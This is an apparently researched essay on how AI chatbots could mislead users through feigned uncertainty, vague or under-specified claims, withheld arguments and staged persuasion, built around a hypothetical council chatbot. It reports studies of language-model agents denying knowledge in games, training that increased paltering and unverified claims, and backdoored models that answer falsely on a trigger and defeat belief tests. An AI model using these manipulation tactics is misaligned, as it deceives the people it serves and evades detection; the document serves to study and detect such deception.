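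Jung and Kwon found one way to detect someone who is pretending not to know. If investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers probably had it all along. On Mill Street, a chatbot that says it has no figures on trade might report a fall of 5% after the resident mentions a rumour of a 20% fall. The test assumes that the speaker did not look up the figure in the meantime, which many chatbots can do.

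### Do listeners distrust silence?

People are less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. In a simple laboratory disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, and senders predicted this accurately on average. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, found that senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report instead of one.

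*Deceptive Communication* compared direct lies with claimed ignorance, partial truth and silence in an experiment, and found that senders also prefer evasion to direct lies, especially when the evasion is a partial truth.

AI agents also seem to read little into omissions. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play a game in which a sender described something, such as a used car, to a receiver that could check only a few claims. The receiver knew that the sender had full information, so it could rule out ignorance as the reason for an omission. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far the receiver's guesses about unmentioned features fell below the averages it started with. A score of zero means that silence made no difference. The five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10 in games with 12 features, and several scored almost exactly zero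 in games with 24.

Senders in that game paid a small cost for every claim, so they made some omissions only to avoid the cost, and extreme suspicion would have been a mistake. Omissions are even harder to interpret when the listener cannot see the costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about these costs can even lead speakers to disclose unfavourable news systematically.

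The clearest evidence that it matters to know who has information comes from a game between AI agents. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four agents chose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent who did not share it. Agents who chose the fourth room lost a point, and only one agent knew which room that was. In the basic version, the others did not know that anyone had this information. Informed agents behaved deceptively in 73% of games, under a broad definition that includes staying silent.

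Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them had information about the rooms' safety, without saying which agent. Deception fell in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games with false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge rose from one to 42 out of 392, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which another agent still entered the bad room fell from 88% to 0.4%.

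This fits the theory fairly well. An informed agent could safely stay silent while nobody suspected that anyone had the information. Once everyone did, most models disclosed it, and the rest could still plead ignorance because nobody knew which agent had it. Casey and colleagues suspect that the change came largely from agents pressing one another to say who knew. Agents were also told to maximise their scores, and the informed one was told that its knowledge was secret, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

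### How stated confidence affects reliance

No published experiment appears to have measured how well an AI system can persuade people by feigning uncertainty. There is more evidence on how people respond to an AI system's stated confidence, which gives some idea of the effect feigned uncertainty could have.

Hedges can strongly affect whether people accept an answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the wrong turns in a joint task cut acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. In another condition, an automatic method placed the hedges and sometimes misplaced them, which lowered people's ratings of both correctness and confidence. A persuader could presumably get the same effect by deliberately hedging a true answer.

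People do not take low confidence entirely at face value, though. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI system had correctly said which colour of dot was most common in a brief animation. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the system's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Li and Steyvers described the judgements with the equation

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

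where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the stated figure. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. With those values, they would expect a system that states 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and one that states 20% to be right about 41% of the time.

Participants also learned from feedback. When the system consistently understated its confidence, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 88% in the last ten. When high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. A persuader that feigns doubt only about inconvenient facts would be harder to correct for than one that always understates its confidence. The Mill Street resident also gets no feedback after each reply on whether the chatbot was right.

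An AI's displayed uncertainty can also affect people's self-confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Uncertainty scores for the whole answer, or for each step of its reasoning, made participants less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more. Scores for each step also made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. Highlighting individual uncertain words increased agreement, and no version reliably improved accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) similarly found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, which sometimes left them worse calibrated.

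The effect on decisions is less consistent. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered a good deal. Wording may matter too, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. If this holds for persuasion, a chatbot that says it is unsure might have more effect than one that says the evidence is unsettled.

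### Comparing stated and elicited confidence

A hedge from a language model is weak evidence of real doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by only about 2.2. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than language models did.

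To detect feigned doubt, a tester needs a measure of the model's confidence other than its wording. One option is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers conflict. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares that consistency with how sure the wording sounds. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the consistency. Mismatches are common even when a model has no motive to mislead, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the doubt was feigned.

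Researchers can also ask a model directly what it believes. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models report how likely each of their answers was to be true, which they call belief, and how firmly they could defend it, which they call commitment. When they told one model, Qwen3-32B, to give false answers while seeming honest, its average commitment on one benchmark was 0.44 and its belief was 0.07. Asking it to sound as certain as possible raised commitment to 0.85, but belief barely changed, at 0.05. Belief also stayed fairly low when the model judged its deceptive answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions.

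Asad and colleagues studied overstated confidence, but the same comparison could help detect feigned doubt. Suppose the council's chatbot calls the effect on trade "still unclear", but the same model, given the same report in a fresh conversation, gives a fall in trade a probability of 0.95. The tester could then have the chatbot argue the other side. If the doubt disappears when a fall in trade helps its case, ordinary caution doesn't explain the doubt well.

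Such a test depends on the model's answers in the fresh conversation. Asad and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87, so a low score no longer revealed which answers were false. A model trained to report the same doubt in every conversation could defeat a test for feigned uncertainty in the same way.

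## How can vague wording shift a belief?

When the council's chatbot calls the effect on trade "still unclear", a tester can compare that doubt with the same model's answer in a fresh conversation. The claim that "traders elsewhere have seen strong results" is harder to test because it doesn't specify which traders, how many, or how large a rise counts as strong. It would fit almost any set of figures, yet the resident may conclude from it that takings rose.

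### Vague, ambiguous, general or merely suggested

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. "Strong" is vague because no particular percentage separates strong results from ordinary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness uses obesity to distinguish vagueness from ignorance. Better measurement settles whether some people are obese, but in other cases the concept itself doesn't determine the answer.

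An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and each meaning may be exact. "Footfall" can mean the number of people who walk down a street or the number who enter a shop, and a council could count either.

A general statement covers many possibilities but has a clear boundary. "Takings changed by less than 20%" covers both a rise and a fall, but anyone with the accounts could check it. Lipman (2025) notes in *Why is Language Vague?* that "above six feet" is less informative than "six foot two" but isn't vague.

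An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying it. The chatbot's reply about the four new cafés relies on one, because the resident assumes that it answers her question about trade. If she objects later, the chatbot can truthfully say that it never mentioned takings.

### Weak claims, shifting terms and retreats

People often take a weak claim for a strong one. Suppose the chatbot writes that "studies suggest closures may help some shops". This would be true if two studies had each found one shop with higher takings, and such studies would probably exist whether or not the Mill Street closure would work. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the resident's credence should stay near 0.25. If she remembers the sentence as "studies show that closures help shops" and treats that as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, her credence rises to 0.5. A fact-checker would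 find no error in the chatbot's sentence, because the resident supplied the stronger claim herself.

A term can also change its meaning partway through an argument, which logicians call equivocation. The chatbot might argue that closures raise footfall, that shops with more footfall take more money, and that takings on Mill Street will therefore rise. Closures may well raise footfall if it means people walking down the street, but takings depend on how many people come into the shop, and the chatbot has given no evidence about that. The resident can expose the gap by replacing "footfall" with its meaning each time it appears.

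Another move is to make a bold claim and retreat to a safe one when challenged. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was pleasant land behind a ditch, hard to hold against a serious attack. The motte was a dank stone tower that was easy to defend but that nobody wanted to live in. People retreated to the motte when attacked and returned to the bailey once the attackers gave up.

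On Mill Street, the bold claim might be that the closure will revive the shops. When the resident mentions that takings fell in the neighbouring town, the chatbot answers that it only meant that shopping streets have to adapt, which she can hardly dispute. Two replies later it is again describing how the shops will recover. An honest speaker who loses an argument should also retreat to what the evidence supports, so the sign of this method is the return to the bold claim without new evidence.

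Shackel mainly criticized postmodernist philosophy, using Michel Foucault's writing on truth as one example. Foucault makes dramatic claims about truth and power, but he also defines "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Under that definition, his claims are defensible but rather dull.

In a later post on the Practical Ethics blog, Shackel objected to calling the motte and bailey a fallacy, because a fallacy is a fault in a single argument. A motte and bailey is a body of claims, and different people may defend different parts of it. This matters for chatbots because they talk to many people separately. The council's chatbot could make the bold claim to every resident and retreat only with the few who object, and the other residents wouldn't know about the retreat unless they compared conversations.

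### A chain of small steps

A persuader can also lead someone to a surprising conclusion through many small steps, each of which seems safe. Suppose the resident gives each step a credence of 0.98 and the steps are independent. The probability that all of them are true is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each step:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

After thirty-five steps, the chain is slightly more likely than not to contain a false step. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but if she treated each step as settled once she had agreed to it, she would think the argument supports the conclusion much more than it does. If the steps are not independent, the probability that all twenty are true could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98. It is highest when they all depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all true or all false.

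Vague words make it easy to accept a series of small steps that ends in a false conclusion. Lipman's version of the sorites, an ancient puzzle, uses the word "tall". A person ten feet high is certainly tall, and anyone within a thousandth of an inch of a tall person's height seems to be tall too. But repeating that step 119,000 times leads to the conclusion that a person one inch high is tall.

Someone who is sure that the starting point is true and the conclusion is false must believe that at least one step fails, so the probabilities she gives to the steps failing must add up to at least 1. If a total of 1 is spread evenly over 119,000 steps, each step has a less than one in 100,000 chance of failing, which is far too small to notice. She can therefore be right to reject the conclusion even if she can't say where the argument went wrong.

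The chatbot could use the same method by proposing to close Mill Street on Sunday mornings, which the resident supports, and then repeatedly asking whether another half-hour would make a difference. It could lead her to accept a permanent closure without suggesting any single change that seemed worth objecting to. Her best defence is to judge the permanent closure directly, rather than as the last of several hundred half-hours.

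### Why a coarse message need not mislead

A listener who knows why a speaker is being imprecise can allow for it. Economists study this with models of cheap talk, in which the speaker can say anything without direct penalty and the listener cannot check the speaker's claims, unlike the salesman's claims in Milgrom's model. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased adviser in such a model divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth is in.

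An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version that also fits Mill Street. Suppose a residents' panel must decide how much of the street to close, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The chatbot knows the share t that would suit the residents best, while the panel thinks every value of t is equally likely. The panel wants to close exactly t, but the council wants t + 0.1, and the panel knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the share closed and the share it wanted.

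If the panel believed exact figures, the chatbot would add 0.1 to each of them, so exact figures can't be credible. But the chatbot can credibly choose between two phrases, such as "a little" and "a lot":

1. Let c be the cut between them. After "a little", the panel knows only that t is between 0 and c, so it closes the midpoint, c/2. After "a lot", it closes (1 + c)/2.
2. When t is exactly c, the council must be indifferent between the two results. Otherwise the chatbot would use the phrase the council preferred on both sides of the cut. The council's ideal share, c + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the two results:

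   c + 0.1 = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2

3. The right-hand side simplifies to c/2 + 0.25, so c = 0.3.

The panel closes 0.15 of the street after "a little" and 0.65 after "a lot". A third phrase is not possible here, because the same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three intervals would total more than 1.2, but the whole range is 1. A third phrase becomes possible if the bias is below 1/12. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the chatbot cannot credibly tell the panel anything.

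The panel's decisions are correct on average. When the chatbot says "a lot", the best share could be anything from 0.3 to 1, and the panel closes the average, 0.65. Listening to the chatbot also reduces the panel's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The imprecision hurts the council, whose average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if the panel could trust exact figures. In this model, a biased speaker is imprecise because nobody would believe anything more exact.

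This result depends on how the panel interprets the words. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that messages in the basic model have no meaning beyond how the speaker uses them. The panel understands "a lot" because it knows exactly when the chatbot would say it. If the chatbot kept the same cut but the panel relied on its own sense of the phrase and closed 0.8 of the street, the panel would close 0.15 too much on average. Vague wording therefore misleads people in a consistent direction only if they take it to mean more than the speaker's usage justifies.

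Laboratory tests partly support the theory. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from receivers', and that both earned about what the most informative equilibrium predicts. But senders still revealed more than the theory predicts. A language model told to persuade might be less forthcoming than they were.

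### Why language is vague at all

In Crawford and Sobel's model, "a lot" is general rather than vague, because it has a sharp boundary at 0.3. In a paper first written in 1999, Lipman argues that standard game theory cannot explain true vagueness. Having something to hide is an obvious reason to be vague, but people also use vague words when they want to be understood. Lipman proves that when speaker and listener want the same thing, no vague language can do better than the best precise one.

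He illustrates this with a driver who has to collect a Mr X, one of three people waiting at an airport. The driver can see who is tallest, and a colleague who knows Mr X's height can say only "tall" or "short". The best rule is to say "tall" if Mr X is above the median height of the population. The driver then approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short", and is right 58% of the time. If "tall" instead has a blurred boundary, the colleague's probability of using it rises steadily from 0 for the shortest people to 1 for the tallest. The driver should still make the same choices, but is right only 50% of the time.

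Lipman thinks the model leaves something out, and he does not conclude that people should give up vague words. He suggests that people's knowledge may itself be vague, so they have no precise belief to report. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, defend a Bayesian account in which vague words can be more informative than precise ones. Lipman replies that their account relies on the assumption that speakers find it harder to state their probabilities directly. Franke, in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, suggests that some vagueness comes from averaging over many speakers, who have learned slightly different meanings for the same word.

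If honest speakers need vague words, using one is weak evidence of bad faith. The listener also has a harder task than the panel, because no one can tell her exactly what the speaker counts as "strong".

### How differently people read the same words

People can use the same words for probability to mean very different odds. In 1951, American intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

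The same could happen if the chatbot calls higher takings "likely" because it gives them a probability of 0.55. A resident who uses "likely" for probabilities around 0.8 would become far too confident, though a neighbour who uses it for anything above 0.5 would not. Some readers will take a word to mean less than the speaker intended, so these differences don't always help a persuader. They do help if most readers err in the direction the persuader wants, or if it can choose different words for different people, as a chatbot can. Asking for a number removes much of this freedom, although the number may still be false.

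### Weasel words and empty rhetoric in language models

Liang and colleagues' study of language models, which found that training on human feedback increased paltering, also measured vaguer kinds of misleading language. Liang and colleagues took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Besides paltering, they looked for three forms:

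- *Weasel words*: vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities, such as "many experts say".
- *Empty rhetoric*: fluent language that adds no substance.
- *Unverified claims*: confident statements with no evidence behind them.

After training, all four became more common in an online shopping task, in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and in answers to political questions.

| Increase after training | Shopping | Assistant scenarios | Political questions |
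|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

Raters liked the results. In the shopping task, more than 80% of replies received the top rating after training, an increase of 48%.

However, the vaguest language harmed shoppers the least. Before training, weasel words lowered the score for how well a purchase suited the shopper by 0.15, while unverified claims lowered it by 0.58. After training, weasel words had no significant effect, but unverified claims still lowered the score by 0.53. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training.

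One possible reason is that, after training, the alternative to hedging was often a confident invention, which is more misleading than a word like "may". When one model had no information about a feature the user wanted, it acknowledged this 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. It claimed that the product had the feature in 21% of cases before training and 85% afterwards.

Liang and colleagues also measured indifference to truth directly. Their Bullshit Index is

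1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that the statement is true. A model that always asserts what it believes scores close to 0, and so does one that always asserts the opposite, because the claims of both depend on their beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores close to 1. Training raised the index by about 0.285. The index is less useful for detecting strategic vagueness, because it treats every claim as a plain "true" or "false". A persuader that chooses a vague phrase precisely because it knows the truth isn't indifferent to it.

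When researchers asked models for political opinions, weasel words were the most common of the four forms, appearing in 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 83% (GPT-4o-mini) of answers. Some of this may be reasonable caution, since phrases such as "it could be argued" count as weasel words even when a question is disputed. Giving the models a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint made other forms more common. In Llama 3.3 70B's answers, empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% and paltering from 0% to 19%.

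Conflicts of interest had a broader effect. When models were prompted to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial interests, all four forms became more common. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weasel words rose by 13.9% and unverified claims by 26.7%. The council's chatbot is in a similar position because it serves both the resident and the council. Most models used fewer weasel words when asked to reason step by step before answering, but empty rhetoric and paltering increased.

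These rates are approximate, because agreement between human raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did the labelling matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates.

### Claims too unspecific to trace

Vagueness can also hide where a claim came from. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) start from the fact that people rarely check public claims themselves and instead rely on chains of testimony, inference and institutional approval, and on a good deal of unspoken trust. Moldoveanu and Baum list strategic under-specification (deliberately leaving out detail) alongside distortion, omission and fabrication as ways to exploit that trust.

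They argue that echo chambers and the spread of misinformation do not adequately explain such behaviour. They instead explain it by the commitments and entitlements that come with making a claim. Roughly, someone who asserts something commits to defending it, and listeners who trust the speaker feel entitled to rely on it and repeat it. A speaker who leaves a claim under-specified can gain that trust while making the commitment very hard to enforce.

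Suppose the chatbot tells the resident that "an independent review found that the neighbouring scheme performed well". The review exists, but it measured air quality. If the chatbot had named the review and what it measured, she could have seen that it had nothing to do with trade. Instead, she tells a neighbour that independent experts found the closure good for the shops, and he repeats this at a council meeting.

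Moldoveanu and Baum propose auditing the chain of inferences behind a claim. An auditor on Mill Street would ask the neighbour who he heard the claim from, ask the resident what she had read, and compare the chatbot's sentence with the review. The resident turned the chatbot's vague claim into a false one, but the chatbot had left out the detail that would have prevented her mistake.

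## How do formal theories of argument represent manipulation?

Computer scientists have a standard notation for recording which statements bear on which others. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and recording only which of them attack which. A set of arguments together with its attacks is called an argumentation framework, and a fixed rule determines from the attacks alone which arguments to accept. This makes it possible to calculate how which arguments are accepted would change if one speaker withheld an argument.

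### One withheld argument

Suppose the council hosts an online discussion of the closure. Its chatbot argues that takings will rise because more people will walk past the shops (argument *a*). A resident replies that takings fell in the neighbouring town after a similar closure (*b*), which attacks *a*. A shopkeeper answers that roadworks there kept customers away (*c*), which attacks *b*. The council's report, which only the chatbot has, shows that takings fell before the roadworks began (*d*), which attacks *c*.

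Dung's most cautious rule accepts a set of arguments called the grounded extension. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, restate his definitions. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another, and it defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. To find it, one starts with the empty set, replaces it with everything it defends, and repeats until nothing changes. If the chatbot discloses *d*, the calculation runs as follows:

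1. Nothing attacks *d*, so even the empty set defends it. The set becomes {*d*}.
2. *d* attacks *c*, the only attacker of *b*, so {*d*} defends *b*. The set becomes {*b*, *d*}.
3. Neither *b* nor *d* attacks *b*, so the set does not defend *a*, and the calculation stops.

The resident's objection stands, so the chatbot's claim falls. If the chatbot withholds *d*, nothing attacks *c*, so the first step gives {*c*}. Since *c* attacks *b*, the second step gives {*a*, *c*}, and the chatbot's claim stands.

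The chain comes from Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. Nobody has to lie for the verdict to change. The resident and the shopkeeper believe what they say, and the chatbot could have offered *a* in good faith before anyone mentioned the neighbouring town. But once the shopkeeper has spoken, the chatbot has enough information to see that its claim fails. Rahwan and Larson regard hiding an argument as a more insidious kind of lie than inventing one, and as "almost impossible to detect in practice".

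### An addition that nobody accepts

A persuader can also change the verdict by adding an argument. Suppose an auditor has found the traders' association's figures unreliable. Nobody disputes the auditor, so the finding stands. The chatbot then mentions a consultant who criticised the auditor's methods, and says the association has criticised the consultant's. Each of the three now has an attacker, so the empty set defends nothing and the grounded extension is empty. The auditor's finding no longer stands, even though nobody has accepted the consultant's criticism.

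Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, show that most of the established rules for accepting arguments allow new arguments to remove a conclusion without establishing a rival one. They point out that one agent could use this to deceive another. The tactic resembles the tobacco industry's spreading of exaggerated doubt. It depends on a loop of attacks between arguments. For many rules, Kampik and Nieves prove that new arguments can't have this effect unless they create such a loop or add an attack that starts from one.

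### Strength and support

Real arguments are rarely all or nothing, and they support each other as well as attack. Quantitative frameworks therefore give each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1 and calculate a final strength from its attackers and supporters. Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, use a common formula called DF-QuAD. It first computes a balance:

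f = (product of 1 − strength over all attackers) − (product of 1 − strength over all supporters)

A product over no arguments counts as 1. If τ is the initial strength, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ)f when f is positive and τ + τf when f is negative. The final strength is therefore τ(1 − s) for an argument with one attacker of strength s and no supporters, and τ + (1 − τ)s for an argument with one supporter of strength s and no attackers.

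If all four Mill Street arguments start at 0.8, their final strengths are:

| Argument | *d* disclosed | *d* withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *d*: takings fell before the roadworks | 0.80 | – |
| *c*: roadworks caused the fall | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| *b*: takings fell in the neighbouring town | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| *a*: takings will rise on Mill Street | 0.26 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for counting an argument as credible, omitting *d* again changes whether *a* is credible. The chatbot does not have to leave *d* out entirely. If it mentions *d* so vaguely that readers give it an initial strength of only 0.3, *a* ends at 0.52, still above the threshold. The objection *d* would need a strength of about 0.34 to bring *a* down to 0.5.

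A persuader who controls when people decide can also get the result it wants, even if it eventually discloses everything. As the four arguments arrive in order, the strength of *a* goes from 0.80 to 0.16, then 0.67, then 0.26. Ganguly and colleagues call an argument "safe" if it stays at or above the threshold throughout a discussion and "live" if it is there at the end. The chatbot's claim is not safe, but it is live if the council closes the discussion after the shopkeeper's message.

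These strengths show the direction and rough size of an argument's effect, but they depend on starting values chosen by whoever builds the framework. They are not credences and need not follow Bayes' rule.

### Adding beliefs

A diagram of attacks cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because both put the same argument on the table. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, therefore attach a set of beliefs to each participant at each step of a conversation. A participant can believe an argument, disbelieve it, or do neither, and can hold the same attitudes towards an attack or a support. Participants can also have beliefs about each other's future beliefs. Brännström and colleagues then define the honesty of a move by what the speaker believes:

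- *Truth*: the speaker believes the argument.
- *Lie*: the speaker disbelieves it.
- *Bluff*: the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves it. This is close to Frankfurt's "bullshit", and differs from the everyday bluff about one's intentions.

A speaker conceals an argument relative to a conclusion if the target sees no direct link between them, only a chain of attacks or supports that leads from the argument to the conclusion through at least one other argument.

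Three rules govern how the target's beliefs change. If she believes an argument, believes that it attacks a claim, and knows of no support for the claim, she disbelieves the claim at the next step. If she believes an argument, believes that it supports a claim, and knows of no attack on the claim, she believes the claim at the next step. Otherwise her beliefs stay the same.

The framework also calculates how strong the target finds each argument. It drops any attack or support that she disbelieves, and treats her belief or disbelief in an argument as a further argument for or against it. A claim goes from disbelieved to believed when its strength crosses a chosen threshold. Manipulation succeeds if, for some argument, the target's belief changes, the persuader intended the change, and the persuader concealed something in the sense above.

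Brännström and colleagues illustrate this with a criminal case in which a chatbot encouraged a man's plan to kill the Queen. A harmless conversation can have the same structure. The Mill Street resident says that the closure might help the shops (H), though she doubts it. The chatbot replies that most shoppers want the closure (W), which supports H, even though its input contains a survey showing the opposite. She objects that most shoppers drive (Q), which attacks W. The chatbot answers that the drivers park outside the closed stretch (R), which attacks Q, but it has no information about where they park.

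To put numbers on this, suppose every argument has a base score of 0.3, her belief in an argument adds 0.1, and her disbelief subtracts 0.1. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves's poster *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction* gives a simple strength function in which supporters add their strength and attackers subtract theirs. If nothing falls below zero and each new argument counts from the following step, H has these strengths, with a threshold of 0.3:

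| Step | Strength of H | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | She suggests H but disbelieves it |
| 1 | 0.2 | The chatbot lies about W, and she believes it |
| 2 | 0.8 | W has led her to believe H, and she truthfully objects with Q |
| 3 | 0.4 | Q has made her disbelieve W, and the chatbot bluffs with R, intending her to believe W again |
| 4 | 0.8 | R has removed her objection, and she believes W again |

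The strengths match those Brännström and colleagues report for their own case. The chatbot conceals R relative to W, because she sees R as an answer to her objection, not as a reason to think that shoppers want the closure. Her belief in W returns, as the chatbot intended, so all three conditions hold and the exchange counts as successful manipulation under the framework.

### What the definitions catch and miss

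The example also exposes two problems. The resident's opening remark counts as a lie because she disbelieved it, even though she was only trying out an idea. The final step does not follow from the rules, which make her disbelieve Q but do not restore her belief in W. Brännström and colleagues add that belief by hand and leave rules for such indirect defence to future work.

More seriously, honest persuasion can meet all three conditions. Suppose a pharmacist recommends a generic medicine, the patient objects that anything so cheap must be weaker, and the pharmacist truthfully explains that it contains the same dose of the same ingredient. The pharmacist has changed the patient's belief as intended by answering an objection, and this has the same indirect structure as R. The definition rightly doesn't require dishonesty, but much ordinary explanation would count as manipulation without a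 further test of whether the hidden route misuses the patient's reasoning.

The definition also doesn't cover the withheld argument *d*, because concealment as defined applies only to arguments that the persuader states. Brännström and colleagues do list hiding an argument as a possible strategy, but they describe only hiding an argument that would support the claim under attack, whereas *d* helps the resident by defeating the shopkeeper's reply. They also define intent loosely, as the persuader's belief that the target will come to believe something, so a chatbot that merely predicted a misunderstanding would count as intending it.

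Even so, the definitions are precise enough to test against cases like these, which is harder to do with a phrase such as "hidden influence". A better definition of concealment would have to exclude the pharmacist's case and include the withheld report.

### Detecting deception from what a speaker must know

A listener cannot read a speaker's beliefs but may know what facts the speaker has. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, base a method for detecting manipulation on this knowledge and illustrate it with the last round of the party game Mafia. Three players remain: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only her own. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer. The detective reveals her role and accuses the killer, who then claims to be the detective and accuses her.

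An earlier method classified speakers as deceptive when their own arguments conflicted with each other, directly or through a chain. Arisaka and colleagues show that this method can flag honest speakers and miss liars. If the civilian hears the detective's case and switches her accusation, the method flags her, although she has only changed her mind. It misses the killer because his two false claims are consistent with each other. A careful liar can also announce that two of his arguments attack each other, so that a later contradiction looks like a change of mind.

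In one method for detecting deception, a detective compares what a killer says in public with what he could sincerely accept, given what she knows he knows. Facts take priority over guesses, so an argument that contradicts a known fact cannot defeat that fact. The killer knows his own role, so he could not sincerely accept the claim that he is the detective. When he makes that claim, the detective can tell he is lying. The civilian can't, because she has no facts about his role.

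Each player gives the others a numerical trust score and changes it after using the method to detect deception or honesty. When two players' arguments attack each other and no known fact settles the matter, a listener accepts the argument of the player she trusts more. A liar therefore benefits from a high score, and Arisaka and colleagues note that he can protect it by being vague. If the killer only casts doubt on the detective's story, nobody can show that he is contradicting a fact he knows, since he can't be sure that the game has a detective.

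The Mill Street resident is in the civilian's position. If the chatbot first says that takings rose in the neighbouring town and later calls the effect unclear, she can't tell whether it is correcting itself or being evasive. A tester who can read the chatbot's input is in the detective's position, because the report shows which facts the chatbot had when it made each statement.

### Rules of debate that reward disclosure

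Detection would matter less if participants gained nothing by hiding arguments. A debate rule is strategy-proof if all participants do best by disclosing everything they know, whatever the others do. The example of the withheld report shows that a rule based on the grounded extension is not always strategy-proof, so Rahwan and Larson looked for conditions under which it is.

The conditions depend on what the participants want. Rahwan and Larson first assumed that each participant wants as many of their own arguments as possible to succeed, like a politician who loses face whenever one fails. The rule is then strategy-proof exactly when no participant holds an argument that attacks another of their own, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps, such as the three steps from *d* to *a*.

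With Tohmé, they then studied participants who each aim to get a single argument accepted, as the chatbot does with *a*. A participant never gains by hiding arguments if none of their own arguments directly or indirectly attacks the one they want accepted. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the chatbot also had evidence that the neighbouring town's largest employer had closed that year, and this alone defeated *b*, *a* would stand with or without *d*, and the chatbot would gain nothing by hiding *d*.

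Both results assume that somebody catches invented arguments, much as a court punishes perjury. For cases where participants can also lie, Rahwan and colleagues add the condition that no argument a participant lacks could defend the one they care about. This condition will seldom hold in open conversation, because a language model can nearly always make up a defence.

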